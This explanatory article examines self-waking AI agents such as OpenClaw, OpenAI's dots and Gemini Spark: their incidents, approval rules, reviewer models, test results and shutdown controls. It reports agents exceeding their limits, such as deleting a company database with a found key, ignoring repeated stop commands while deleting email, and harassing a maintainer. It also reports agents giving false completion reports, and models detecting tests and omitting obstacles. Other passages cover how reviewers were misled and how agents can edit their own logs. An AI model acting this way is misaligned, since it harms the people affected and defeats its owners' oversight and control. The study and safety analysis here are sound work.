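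Within the 75%, Shambaugh separates two possibilities. The operator may have written a combative SOUL.md and then neglected the agent, or the agent may have edited the file and made it more combative. The spelling in "Your a scientific programming God!" suggests that a person wrote that line. Other lines read like a model's work, and the operator claims not to know when "Don't stand down" and the line on free speech appeared. Shambaugh suspects a mixture of the two. Researchers who later barred their own agents from editing SOUL.md cited the case as an example of personality drift, but nobody has published earlier versions of the file, so the drift is a guess.

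The agent's own statements are weak evidence. It published a copy of SOUL.md that matches the operator's except for some missing lines at the end, but the operator could upload to the same blog, so the copy doesn't independently confirm the operator's version. The agent also commented that it hadn't received guidance to stop arguing with maintainers until after the incident. Shambaugh advises against relying much on that comment, in which the agent also appeared to say that it had deployed itself.

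The operator's identity, the private messages, the model and the history of SOUL.md all remain unverified. What started the run in which the model wrote the attack is also unverified, and this matters most for heartbeat agents. A reminder the agent managed itself most likely started it, since the operator describes reminders for this kind of check. But the agent also sometimes reported comments to the operator and waited for a reply. If the operator answered "respond how you want" that night, a person's message started the run, even though the message didn't mention an attack.

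Shambaugh argues that it makes little difference whether a person ordered the attack, because targeted harassment is now easy and hard to trace either way. One commenter on his second post disagreed, arguing that blurring the distinction lets people who misuse an agent pass the result off as an innocent malfunction. Shambaugh is right about the effect on a victim, but the commenter has the better point for someone deciding whether to run such an agent. A well-meaning owner has little to learn from an attack that the operator ordered, but if nobody ordered it, vague instructions and a few days of inattention were enough to cause it.

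### Two weeks with six agents

The matplotlib case lacks any record of what happened inside the agent, but *Agents of Chaos*, a laboratory study, has plenty of such records. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 interacting with six OpenClaw agents and trying to make them fail. Each agent ran day and night on its own virtual machine, with an email account and access to the chat service Discord. The agents could run any command on their machines and change any file in their workspaces, including their own instructions.

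The web version of *Agents of Chaos* acknowledges that this setup ignored OpenClaw's security recommendations, under which strangers should have no direct access to an agent's chat channels. An owner who followed them would be much less exposed to privacy breaches like those in the study. In one, someone the agent's owner didn't know invented an urgent problem and got the agent to hand over a list of 124 emails. The agents' trouble with finishing a job depends less on who can write to them.

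#### Work that didn't end

One owner told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, an instruction most people would consider clear enough. The agent repeatedly replied to messages it had already answered, because nobody had told it when to consider a message dealt with. The owner first had it devise its own way of tracking replies, then restricted it to unread messages. Getting the instruction right took several days. This real case resembles the invented example of the overnight reminders to Harris.

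The two agents that answered each other for nine days also designed a protocol for coordinating agents and saved it as a skill. Nobody had asked them to do this, so an exchange with no end condition can lead agents to take on new goals.

Agents can sometimes get out of a loop without help. In an earlier attempt to start a loop, the agent Flux mistook its own Discord messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code publicly to compare notes with this twin. Another agent, Ash, correctly worked out what was happening but did not step in. After about six minutes, Flux resolved the confusion and ended the conversation.

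A researcher asked two agents that belonged to someone else to remember all their conversations with her, and each started a file that grew with every exchange. She then sent about ten emails with attachments of roughly 10 megabytes each, until storage ran out and the mail server stopped working. The agents hadn't told their owner about the material they were storing. This kind of fault is easy to miss before something fails, because no single step looked dangerous.

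#### Work that wasn't done

In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when it hadn't. The clearest case began when a researcher gave Ash a made-up password to keep secret and then asked it to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting email. When she kept pressing, it proposed resetting the whole account, which it called the "nuclear" option, and asked her to confirm, and she approved twice.

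Ash then wiped the email setup on its own machine and reported that the reset was complete. But the message containing the secret was still in the mailbox on the email provider's website, where Ash's owner could read it. Ash had lost its access to email, and the owner had to reinstall the mail software by hand. The next day, he asked for a summary of events to post, and Ash described the episode publicly under the phrase "Nuclear options work".

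If a heartbeat agent saved a false report in its notes, it would start its next run from that false information, and its owner would have no reason to check.

Ash made a subtler mistake when another researcher complained that it had published his name. It removed the name from its files and assured him that "the record is gone", but the name was still in the conversation the model was working from. Under further pressure, it agreed to leave the server and announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding. But each time somebody wrote to it, the software woke it and it responded again, because it had no way to ignore a message.

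#### How much of this was autonomous

*Agents of Chaos* uses the word "autonomous" cautiously, and one incident shows why. Before the planned loop experiments, two agents seemed to be stuck in an endless exchange, and their owner panicked and took one of them offline. In fact, a user had been stepping in every few messages to make them write more. The owner had access to the machines and the chat but still mistook a person's prompting for an agent's initiative. Outsiders reading MJ Rathbun's blog had far less evidence for judging whether a person was prompting the agent.

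People started most of the agents' actions during the study and supplied most of the high-level direction. According to the paper, most actions that seemed autonomous involved some human oversight, though in the web version this claim covers only the period before the upgrade that repaired the scheduled jobs. Even after the upgrade, the agents rarely or never scheduled their own work without explicit instructions.

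This caution also applies to the matplotlib case. MJ Rathbun managed its own reminders, but by the operator's account it did so because the operator had told it to. In both cases a person supplied the standing instruction, and the trouble came from how the agent carried it out, so neither case is evidence that early OpenClaw agents gave themselves a schedule and a mission.

### What each source can prove

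| | The matplotlib case | *Agents of Chaos* |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | The public internet | A laboratory where researchers were trying to cause failures |
| People affected | A volunteer who had no say in the agent's use | Mostly the researchers and the agents' owners |
| Records | GitHub activity and blog posts, but no private messages | Chat logs, which the researchers published |
| What started the runs | Probably scheduled reminders, on the operator's word | Mostly messages from people |
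| Number of agents | One | Six |

In the matplotlib case, an account run largely by software attacked a person over a closed pull request, and the attack stayed up while the agent continued working elsewhere. Anyone could see this on GitHub, but the case doesn't prove that the model alone decided to attack.

*Agents of Chaos* can show causes more clearly, because a reader can follow the chat from a researcher's request to the agent's false report. But twenty people were looking for ways to break six agents, so the number of failures they found doesn't show how often an ordinary agent fails. The researchers acknowledge this. They wanted to show that certain failures can happen, which takes only one example of each, and did not try to estimate rates. Both sources also date from February 2026, when the models were weaker and OpenClaw's timers were less reliable.

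Stronger evidence would be a harmful run outside a laboratory, with a log showing that a timer started it and a record of what the owner had written beforehand.

### Other cases

Willison mentions that in December 2025, agents in AI Village, a public experiment, sent unsolicited "acts of kindness" to well-known programmers. He considered this a waste of the programmers' time, but much less serious than a public attack. The incident shows that agents with a friendly goal can also become a nuisance to people who never asked for anything.

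Several well-publicised cases from 2026 did not involve a timer, as far as anyone has reported. In April, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the main database and the backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to *‘No warning, no confirmation’* in The Indian Express, the agent was doing a routine task when it had a problem with its login details. It found a different access key elsewhere in the system and used it to delete the data. The company later restored a partial backup. The fault lay in a key that allowed deletion without confirmation. The agent hadn't been running unwatched for days, and a shorter session would have made no difference.

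The OpenClaw agent that deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, a researcher at Meta, was also working on something she had asked for. Another user asked an OpenClaw agent for a place in a popular morning class at an Australian gym. Without being asked, the agent removed another member from the waiting list, then apologised but couldn't put the person back. As with the damage to Shambaugh's reputation, the agent harmed one person while serving another's goal. The gym story comes secondhand from Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, so its details may be inaccurate.

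The newsletter also cites figures from The Guardian on the Loss of Control Observatory, a project that collects reports of AI systems behaving in ways their users didn't intend. By the time of the article, it had recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026, including over 300 in July, nearly twice the number for June. The reports are posts on the social network X, so the count could rise because more people use agents or post about them, even if agents behaved no worse. The published figures also don't separate scheduled runs from runs a user requested, so they don't show whether running on a schedule makes harm more likely.

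Of the later cases, one from October 2026 most resembles a heartbeat agent getting out of control. NDTV's *I Love You* reports a post by a pseudonymous X user who had been ill and went to bed without telling the two OpenClaw agents on their laptop. At around 11pm, one agent asked the other whether it had heard from the user. Over the next six hours, the agents searched the laptop for contact details, found the user's address and looked for ways to reach the emergency services. The user wrote that each agent had sent more than 60 messages. The agents would have called 911, but they had no means of making phone calls.

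Nobody had asked the agents for anything that evening, and they took a sleeping person's silence as a reason to do more. Their goal was reasonable, since most owners would want an agent to raise the alarm if they were really in danger. But the agents had no rule for how long to wait or when to stop, and a false emergency call can take help away from someone who needs it. The user, who seems to have found the episode touching, has since given the agents the ability to make calls.

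The evidence, however, is only one person's post and screenshots, and NDTV's article doesn't mention any independent check or explain what woke the agents. At OpenClaw's default setting, a heartbeat would have started each agent only about once every 30 minutes, whereas 60 messages in six hours is one every six minutes. The agents may have sent several messages per run, used a shorter interval, or kept waking each other with their messages. In the last case, a timer might have started the episode but would not have kept it going.

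None of these later cases has a public log showing that a timer started the harmful run. The matplotlib case is still the closest to a well-documented example, but the timer there is inferred from the operator's statement. There may well be other cases that never became public, since an owner would have to notice the harm, trace it to a scheduled run and be willing to admit it. The press reports on PocketOS and the two worried agents leave out what started the run. Owners who post screenshots of an overnight incident could also post OpenClaw's run history for that night.

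## What an agent may do without asking

An agent's approval rules set out which actions it may take alone, which need consent and which it may never take. At 3am, the small firm's agent finds that another of Harris's invoices is overdue, and the owner is asleep. Depending on its approval rules, the agent might wait until morning for her consent to send a reminder, rely on a rule she wrote last week, or let a second program decide in her place. It may also be unable to send the reminder because its designer gave it no way to send email during background work.

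OpenAI's dots combine all four designs, and OpenAI has published tests of them, so they are a good example to follow in detail.

### Background work that only reads

OpenAI calls a dot's unassigned background work "proactive research", and its help page, quoted by Search Engine Journal, lists the limits on that work. The dot can read connected sources that its user has permitted and save private notes. Its research tools cannot directly send messages to other people, change content through plugins (the connections to other apps), or control a browser or computer. Users can adjust much of what a dot does through settings called Custom Rules, but neither these settings nor the dot can lift the limits on proactive research.

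This limit doesn't depend on the model's judgement, as a line in SOUL.md does. If a dot wrongly decided to email Harris, none of its research tools could send the message.

The read-only limit applies to proactive research. Scheduled checks follow different rules, so if an owner asks her dot to look for late payments every night, that job might not be read-only. Even under the limit, a dot can record a false conclusion in its notes and rely on it the next day, when it has an assignment and its full set of tools.

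OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the model that powered dots at their launch, describes a test in which dots received notifications that encouraged unsupported conclusions or inappropriate actions. OpenAI found no misaligned behaviour in 151 tasks.

### Approval before consequential acts

An agent can also prepare an action on its own and leave the last step to a person. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) gives the example of a dot that notices an unsent invoice and prepares it for approval. According to Mint's *OpenAI’s Dots can act on your behalf*, dots need explicit consent to change a password or permanently delete data.

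Purchases have the strictest check. In November, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets a dot fill a shopping basket and pay. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the user must approve each purchase with a security check, such as a face or fingerprint scan, which the model can't supply. The dot never sees the card number, and the shop receives a substitute code. But Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* points out that a dot can also make approved purchases with cards the user has saved on shops' websites. The security check may not apply to those purchases.

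Many other approvals depend on the model identifying when it needs to ask. OpenAI gives the model a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to ask, for example before a purchase or certain kinds of message. In early tests, people who tried to trick dots found weaknesses in how the dots handled sensitive information and asked for consent. OpenAI revised the policy, and the problems did not recur in the scenarios it retested, including some in which the user had told the dot never to ask permission.

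Google's help page *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* says Spark is designed to ask before it sends communications, makes purchases, modifies the user's data or submits web forms. It also asks before each task that involves browsing, and hands the browser to the user for certain steps, such as entering a password.

Yet the same page advises users to avoid scheduling tasks they consider sensitive. Google warns that a user who is offline when a schedule runs may not be able to stop an unintended action. It doesn't promise that Spark will always ask for confirmation before a sensitive action, so a purchase scheduled for the night might go through without her approval. Google calls Spark experimental and describes the user's active supervision as the most important protection, but that is hard to provide for a task meant to run while she is away.

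### Rules written in advance

An owner who won't be available at 3am can answer some of the agent's questions beforehand. With the Custom Rules that Digital Trends describes, the owner of the small firm might let her dot label emails, require it to get approval before sending them, and block it from deleting any.

Written instructions can be more precise than these settings. Tom's Guide suggests telling a dot that it may draft emails but must get approval for the exact wording and recipients, and that approval of one message doesn't cover later ones. Another rule is that a budget is "not authorization to buy something". An owner who says she can spend $100 on a coffee maker may only want suggestions.

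As with OpenClaw's text files, the model still has to interpret these rules. A dot can also have more access than its owner remembers. According to Search Engine Journal, dots share plugin permissions with ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, so an agent that works overnight could now use a connection she made months ago for a single chat.

People also tend to write rules that are too broad. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's staff let Codex run any command beginning with "python" without asking. Python is a general programming language, so this rule permits almost anything. The staff presumably wanted fewer interruptions, but their rule was not based on how much harm a command could do.

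OpenAI plans to let Wallet users approve purchases in advance too. According to Perez, in *ChatGPT’s new Wallet lets AI agents shop and check out for you*, users could set spending limits, categories of goods or time periods. Ordinary software can enforce a spending limit exactly, so this could be safer than a written instruction about money. Purchases within the limit would also no longer require a fingerprint check.

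### A second model as the approver

Rules can't cover every case, so some companies have a second model review actions, much as Ge proposed for OpenClaw. OpenAI calls its version auto-review and built it first for Codex. Codex normally works in a sandbox, an isolated area where it can read and edit certain files. When an action would reach outside the sandbox, a separate agent approves or refuses it based on the user's intent, the security policy and the likely effect.

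Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 Codex actions from inside OpenAI. Codex took 9,280 of them within the sandbox, so only 720 needed review. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user, who would have faced 720 questions with manual approval.

The reviewer can make mistakes. It stopped 90.3% of the overeager actions in a test built from artificial cases, and testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. It also doesn't check what the agent does inside the sandbox. Still, the reviewer has no task of its own to finish, so it lacks the agent's incentive to get past a refusal.

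For dots, OpenAI added instructions to the reviewer's policy. To test the reviewer, the company edited records of employees' dots at work to make an action unauthorised, for instance by deleting the user's permission. It tested 30 such cases in each of six categories. The reviewer generally did well, but was slightly weaker when it was unclear whether the user had authorised the action.

Anthropic had the same difficulty with auto mode, its equivalent for Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test of an early version on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted. The check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

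The two companies give their reviewers different evidence. Anthropic's check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but none of the agent's prose, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. OpenAI's reviewer is given more of the conversation, including tool results and the agent's updates to the user, according to OpenAI's developer documentation. More context can help a reviewer recognise real consent, but it also exposes the reviewer to misleading text. OpenClaw sent both the timer's prompts and the owner's words as user messages, so a designer who adapted Anthropic's approach for a heartbeat agent would have to make sure the check could distinguish them.

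Either design must also handle a refusal when nobody is available. Anthropic's early version stopped and asked the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If it was running without a screen, it ended the process instead. Ending the process is reasonable for an overnight job, as long as the owner finds out in the morning that the work didn't get done.

### What the tests of GPT-6 Astra found

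In simulated office work, 3% of GPT-6 Astra's outcomes were misaligned, compared with 8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI defines a misaligned outcome as an unintended consequence of a task, such as disclosing data or making an unauthorised transaction. The tasks used realistic applications for email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales. OpenAI made them difficult with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely.

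The 3% and 8% figures are for models that had the confirmation policy, which is the default for users. OpenAI also ran the tests without it.

| Misaligned outcomes | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
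| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy more than halved Sol's rate but hardly changed Astra's, presumably because training had already made Astra careful in most of the same situations. It didn't help Astra with data leaks. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, a page for business customers, advertises 89% fewer unintended outcomes than Sol on a benchmark of its "hardest business scenarios". With the default policy, the system card's figures give a reduction of about 63%, which is a better guide to what a customer gains by changing models.

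These percentages are useful mainly for comparing models on the same tasks, not for predicting how often an agent will fail in everyday use. If an owner's agent acts 180 times a month, she shouldn't apply the 3% rate and expect five bad outcomes, because most of her tasks won't contain traps. But she can't assume that the number is close to zero, since her agent may work in situations that OpenAI didn't test.

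OpenAI also tested dots themselves on a harder selection of the office tasks, and 0.84% of cases had a severe misaligned outcome. This figure counts only severe outcomes, so it doesn't mean that dots are safer than the 3% suggests. In another test, a dot received 500 emails in each of 100 simulated runs, including 166 designed to trick it into leaking information, forwarding mail or diverting a payment. None of the 16,600 attacks worked.

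Two further tests are closer to the problem of an absent owner. In the first, something changed partway through a task, such as the user withdrawing permission. Dots responded correctly in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 in which permission explicitly changed. The four incorrect responses came in cases with some ambiguity about what was allowed.

The second test gave a dot a series of related tasks in which the limits of its authority often changed without anyone saying so. It had to infer the limits from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. The dot exceeded its authority in 8.6% of samples with seven tasks and 19.7% of samples with twelve. If every task had carried the same independent risk, the rate for twelve tasks would have been about 14%. The higher observed rate could be due to chance, but it is also consistent with the dot carrying permissions from earlier tasks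 over into later ones.

OpenAI classed all of these violations as moderate, meaning that a reasonable user might not strongly object. One kind was carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. That might be harmless in a test, but the owner of the small firm would object if her agent mentioned Harris's debts in an email to another customer. Letting the dot reason for longer improved its results on the longer series.

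All these tests come from the company that sells the product, and a model that detects it is being tested may behave better. The figures are also starting to go out of date, because OpenAI had expanded the family of models behind dots by December. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the system card for two newer models, which did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But both were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting that it was being tested.

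### Consent to one email

Suppose a dot drafts a payment reminder to Harris on 1 December, and its owner reads it, changes a word and approves it. On 15 December, while she is on a flight, a different invoice becomes overdue and the dot drafts almost the same email.

Her first consent arguably still counts, because the recipient and purpose are the same and she has already seen nearly all of the wording. An assistant that asked again every fortnight would soon become tiresome. OpenAI said in its December update that dots are now less likely to ask for permission the user has already given.

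But on 1 December she approved a particular message about a debt she knew about. Since then Harris may have disputed the second invoice, or agreed with her by phone to pay both in January. The agent also can't tell from her approval how many reminders she would be happy to send. Anthropic makes the same point when it writes that "one approval isn't a pattern".

What the dot does next depends on the approval rules.

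- During proactive research, it can notice the overdue invoice and save a note, but it can't send the email.
- If a Custom Rule requires approval for every email, it has to ask again, and the draft waits until she lands.
- If a Custom Rule lets it send emails alone, it can send this one. Its authority then comes from the rule, and her approval on 1 December makes no difference.
- If her rules don't settle the matter, the model has to decide whether the confirmation policy requires it to ask. If it tries to send the email and auto-review checks the action, a second model has to judge whether she consented.

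The last case, in which the owner has said nothing either way, is the one to avoid, because both companies found that their reviewers had trouble with unclear consent. An owner can also easily create it by accident. Dots passed every test in which permission explicitly changed, so if she told the dot to stop, it would probably obey.

The safest default is to treat the first consent as covering only the first email. If she wants it to cover more, she can spell out the limits: "Until 31 March, you may send Harris one reminder per unpaid invoice, at his usual address, using the text I approved. Ask me first if he has written or called about the invoice." Software could enforce the date, the address and the number of emails. The model would still have to judge whether something Harris wrote was about the invoice, and she would have to tell it about any phone call.

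### Do people read what they approve?

Asking about everything would avoid this problem if people considered each question carefully. The best measurements of this come from programmers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That doesn't prove they were careless, since most of the commands were probably safe.

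Anthropic therefore also commissioned an experiment. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured, and none of the dangerous commands ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers' attention also seemed to decline. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue, the habit of clicking yes without reading. Testers who got through 50 requests may have been working faster from the start, which could explain part of the drop.

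Using both the person and the automated check would have helped very little in this experiment. The testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed, so together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone.

Anthropic has an interest in this result, because auto mode lets its customers run Claude for longer. The testers were also working on someone else's code and had nothing to lose. A programmer with her own company's database at stake might read more carefully, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. There is also some evidence in favour of asking, since in tests by Qu and colleagues, the coding product that asked before continuing exceeded its instructions less often than those that didn't.

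The experiment may not apply directly to a heartbeat agent. The owner of the small firm might get six requests spread over a day rather than 50 in a row. But she may see a request on her phone between meetings with no idea what led to it, whereas a programmer has just watched the agent work. Nobody seems to have measured how well people judge requests without that context.

Trębacz and colleagues argue that users frustrated by too many questions switch to modes without any checks. Anthropic's figures support this, showing that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts turned off. A strict approval rule may therefore give less protection than a looser one that people keep switched on.

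When an agent asks fewer questions, more depends on the model and its reviewer, whose mistakes are hardest to notice when the owner is away. It may help if the agent asks about larger decisions, such as plans. Claude Code users rejected 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of that difference must come from people routinely revising plans, but it suggests that they read the plans.

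The owner could therefore approve a month's reminders as one plan that lists the customers, wording and dates. The agent could then read mail, prepare drafts and send the planned reminders without asking. It would need to ask only before writing to someone new, spending money or deleting something. If she doesn't answer, the agent should leave the action undone and tell her so in the morning.

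## How a self-waking agent is watched and stopped

An owner may need to stop an agent that is already running, because approval rules can fail or she can change her mind. Closing the chat window won't stop it, because the window only displays the conversation. According to OpenClaw's *How automations work*, OpenClaw's Gateway starts the runs and keeps its schedules in a database that survives a restart. Google warns that if the owner closes her laptop while Gemini Spark is working in the laptop's Chrome browser, Spark may finish the task in a remote browser.

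Some agents pause when their app closes. Willison (2026) noted in February that Anthropic's Claude Cowork ran scheduled tasks only while the computer was awake and the app was open. But if it skipped a task, it ran it when the user came back. OpenClaw's *Manage automations* explains that OpenClaw also runs missed recurring jobs later by default. An owner who switches off her computer to stop a job may therefore trigger the same job when she turns the computer back on to investigate.

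### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, described on 23 February 2026 how she had failed to use her phone to stop her OpenClaw agent. Goldman reports that she had tried the agent on a test inbox for weeks. Then she asked it to check her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete. Her message, which Willison (2026) reproduces, included the words "don't action until I tell you to".

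The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which software shortens a long conversation to fit what the model can read at once. Yue said the agent lost her instruction in the process. It then began deleting mail. One of its commands, labelled "Nuclear option", was meant to trash everything from before 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep.

At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", and finally "STOP OPENCLAW", but it carried on. She wrote that she had to run to her Mac mini to stop it.

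Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails. The "nuclear" command would have spared recent mail, so "entire" may be an exaggeration.

Yue's own request seems to have started the work, so the agent was working as an assistant at the time. Her message asked for the work, and none of these accounts mentions a heartbeat or a scheduled job. One of the agent's comments was "Keep looping until we clear everything old", but an agent can loop like that within a single run. A scheduled run could go wrong in the same way, since a heartbeat in a long conversation can also trigger compaction, and the agent's owner may be asleep when it does.

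Yue's messages probably failed because the software didn't recognise them as commands. OpenClaw ends a run when it receives certain phrases, but only if the phrase is the whole message. A beta release about two days after her post added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list, according to its release notes. The notes don't mention Yue, but the added phrases closely match hers. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists all three of her phrases. By default, any other message sent during a run only guides the model at its next step, so "please stop emailing Harris" might not end the run.

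### The five steps of a full stop

Suppose the owner of the small firm discovers that her agent is sending payment reminders to customers who have already paid. She has five steps to take, and ending that run is only the first.

| Step | What remains if she skips it |
|---|---|
| 1. End the current run | The agent finishes the batch of emails |
| 2. Disable timers and event triggers | The next run starts at 9:30, or earlier if an incoming email can wake the agent |
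| 3. Withdraw credentials | Anything that starts again can still use her mailbox and bank connection |
| 4. Stop helper agents and background programs | A helper keeps writing to its share of the customers |
| 5. Inspect saved instructions and delete the bad ones | The agent reads the same bad rule when she switches it back on |

To stop the current run, the owner can send "/stop" in the conversation where the agent is working. Disabling or removing a scheduled job also ends its active run, but only in OpenClaw *v2026.8.1*, the August release, or later. If neither works, she can shut down the Gateway. This is the first step in OpenClaw's *Operator incident response*, a guide for suspected break-ins, followed by closing off outside access, replacing credentials and reading the logs. Shutting down the Gateway is also the quickest remedy for a runaway agent, as long as she disables the faulty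 job before anything can run again.

OpenClaw has commands to list every job, including disabled ones, and to disable or remove a job by its identifier. The old heartbeat switch still exists, but according to OpenClaw it never turns off all automations, so a separate job for late payments would keep running. A master setting stops everything that runs on a schedule, but a webhook or the end of a background program can still wake the agent.

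Active hours limit when a job may run, which helps with supervision but doesn't stop the job. A user who restricts reminders to office hours is likely to notice a fault sooner. The setting covers one job at a time, so the user's other jobs can still run at night.

**Credentials.** If she revokes the agent's access at her mail provider, the agent can no longer send from her mailbox, even if she has missed a timer. She should then check that existing connections have closed. GitLab's *GHSA-rfqg-qgf8-xr9x* (2026), a security advisory from April, describes a flaw in which OpenClaw replaced a device's access token but left its live sessions open. Cancelling the language model's key is cruder. It cuts the agent off from the model, but OpenClaw can also schedule ordinary commands that don't need one.

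An agent can hand parts of a job to helper agents, which OpenClaw calls sub-agents. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, these helpers don't stop just because the agent that started them finishes or runs out of time. Sending "/stop" in the original agent's conversation cancels its active helpers and any helpers they started. OpenClaw then reports how many stopped and how many cancellations failed.

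If an OpenClaw owner only restarts the Gateway, interrupted helpers can resume automatically once the software confirms that the original user still has authority. An explicit stop prevents them from resuming. Programs that the agent deliberately started in the background keep running even after an explicit stop, and OpenClaw suggests asking the agent to end them. An owner who no longer trusts the agent may prefer to use her computer's task manager. On Cloudflare, a developer can force a helper to stop, but it restarts with its stored data the next time another program calls it.

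The saved instruction that caused the trouble may be in a job's scratch notes, USER.md or MEMORY.md. She should copy these files before changing them, because they may be the best evidence of what happened. She should also search the daily notes, because if she deletes a line from USER.md but leaves the note it came from, the agent could write the line again when it next reviews its notes.

### What disconnection and reset leave behind

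Commercial agents have simpler controls, but the buttons can do less than their names suggest.

| Control | What it stops or deletes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw: disable a job | That job | The job itself, ready to switch on again, and all other jobs |
| OpenClaw: remove a job | That job, permanently | Other jobs and the agent's memory files |
| Dots: disconnect an app | New access to the app | Whatever the dot has already saved from it |
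| Dots: reset | Conversations, memories and scheduled tasks | Probably the app connections, which ChatGPT and Codex share |
| Spark: stop browsing in Chrome | The current web browsing | The task, which may continue with another tool |
| Spark: turn off | Schedules and tasks | Both of them, paused |

If the owner disconnects her bank from a dot, the dot can't read new transactions. But Search Engine Journal reports that the dot keeps what it saved earlier, such as the fact that Harris was three weeks behind in March. The owner can't view individual memories, so she can't check whether the dot still has that one.

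Similarly, disconnecting an app from ChatGPT doesn't automatically delete chats, files or memories, according to OpenAI. Deleting a chat may leave behind a memory made from it, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

With Spark, the Stop button in Chrome's side panel ends only the browsing. Gemini then tries to find a way to continue, and may switch to the remote browser or give up. To cancel the whole task, the user has to press Stop in Spark's own text box. Turning Spark off pauses its schedules and deletes the data saved in its remote browser, including sign-in cookies. Turning it back on resumes those schedules automatically, so someone who turned Spark off because of a faulty schedule should pause that schedule separately before turning Spark back on.

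These controls also require the user to know that something is wrong and be able to reach them. Google warns that schedules can run while the user is offline, which is a good reason not to schedule anything irreversible overnight. A message from the agent can help the user notice a problem sooner. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), dots began texting some American users with unprompted updates in October. However, a dot is unlikely to report a mistake it hasn't recognised.

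### What a useful run record contains

Suppose Harris complains that his accountant received a reminder at 3am. To find out why, the owner needs the answers to five questions.

| Question | Example | Where she could look in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| What woke the agent? | The late-payments job, due at 3:00 | Run history |
| What did it read? | The unpaid invoice and USER.md | Session transcript |
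| Which instruction did it follow? | "Always copy Harris's accountant into payment reminders" | The transcript and saved files, though she may have to infer it |
| What did it do? | Sent one email, with a copy to the accountant | Transcript and sent mail |
| Who had authorised it? | She approved the job, but nobody approved the line in USER.md | Her own messages and the log of changes to jobs |

Public accounts of MJ Rathbun's attack omit the first answer. The third and fifth are easy to confuse, because an agent can correctly follow an instruction that nobody authorised.

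OpenClaw's run history also records separately whether a job ran and whether its result was delivered. A job can run successfully and still count as failed because the warning never reached the owner. By default, OpenClaw keeps the history of finished runs for seven days and removes the session entries of isolated runs after 24 hours. If Harris complains two weeks later, much of the evidence may be gone. She could extend the 24-hour limit or save copies each week, and a deployer with a legal duty to keep logs would have to do something similar.

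A log is weak evidence if the agent can change it. OpenClaw keeps its default log as an ordinary file in a temporary folder and its transcripts in the user's home folder. An agent that can run any command under the same account could presumably edit or delete both. This fits Ge's finding in March that a compromised agent could overwrite its logs. An agent told to free up disk space might also delete old transcripts as clutter, without trying to hide anything.

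Such a log is still useful, especially when it records a mistake. But a log that shows nothing wrong would look the same if someone had removed the bad entries, so a copy that the agent can't reach is better. OpenClaw can send the result of each finished run to a web address, so the owner could collect the results on a separate machine. Records held by others help too. The model provider's bill may show activity at 3am, and the accountant has his own copy of the email. Her sent-mail folder is less reliable if the agent is allowed to delete messages.

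### Authority that expires by default

Stopping an agent by hand depends on somebody noticing a problem. With expiry by default, an agent's authority ends on a set date unless a person renews it, so a forgotten agent eventually loses the power to act.

OpenClaw switches off a recurring job after ten consecutive failed runs. This stops a job that keeps failing because its login has expired, but not one that sends the wrong email every day, since those runs count as successful. An expiry date on the job ends it even if every run appears to succeed.

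The owner of the small firm might set these limits:

| Authority | When it ends | What happens without renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail and list late invoices | After 90 days | The agent stops reading her mail |
| Send the approved reminder | At the end of each month | It prepares drafts but can't send them |
| Offer Harris a 5% discount | After 48 hours | It has to ask her again |

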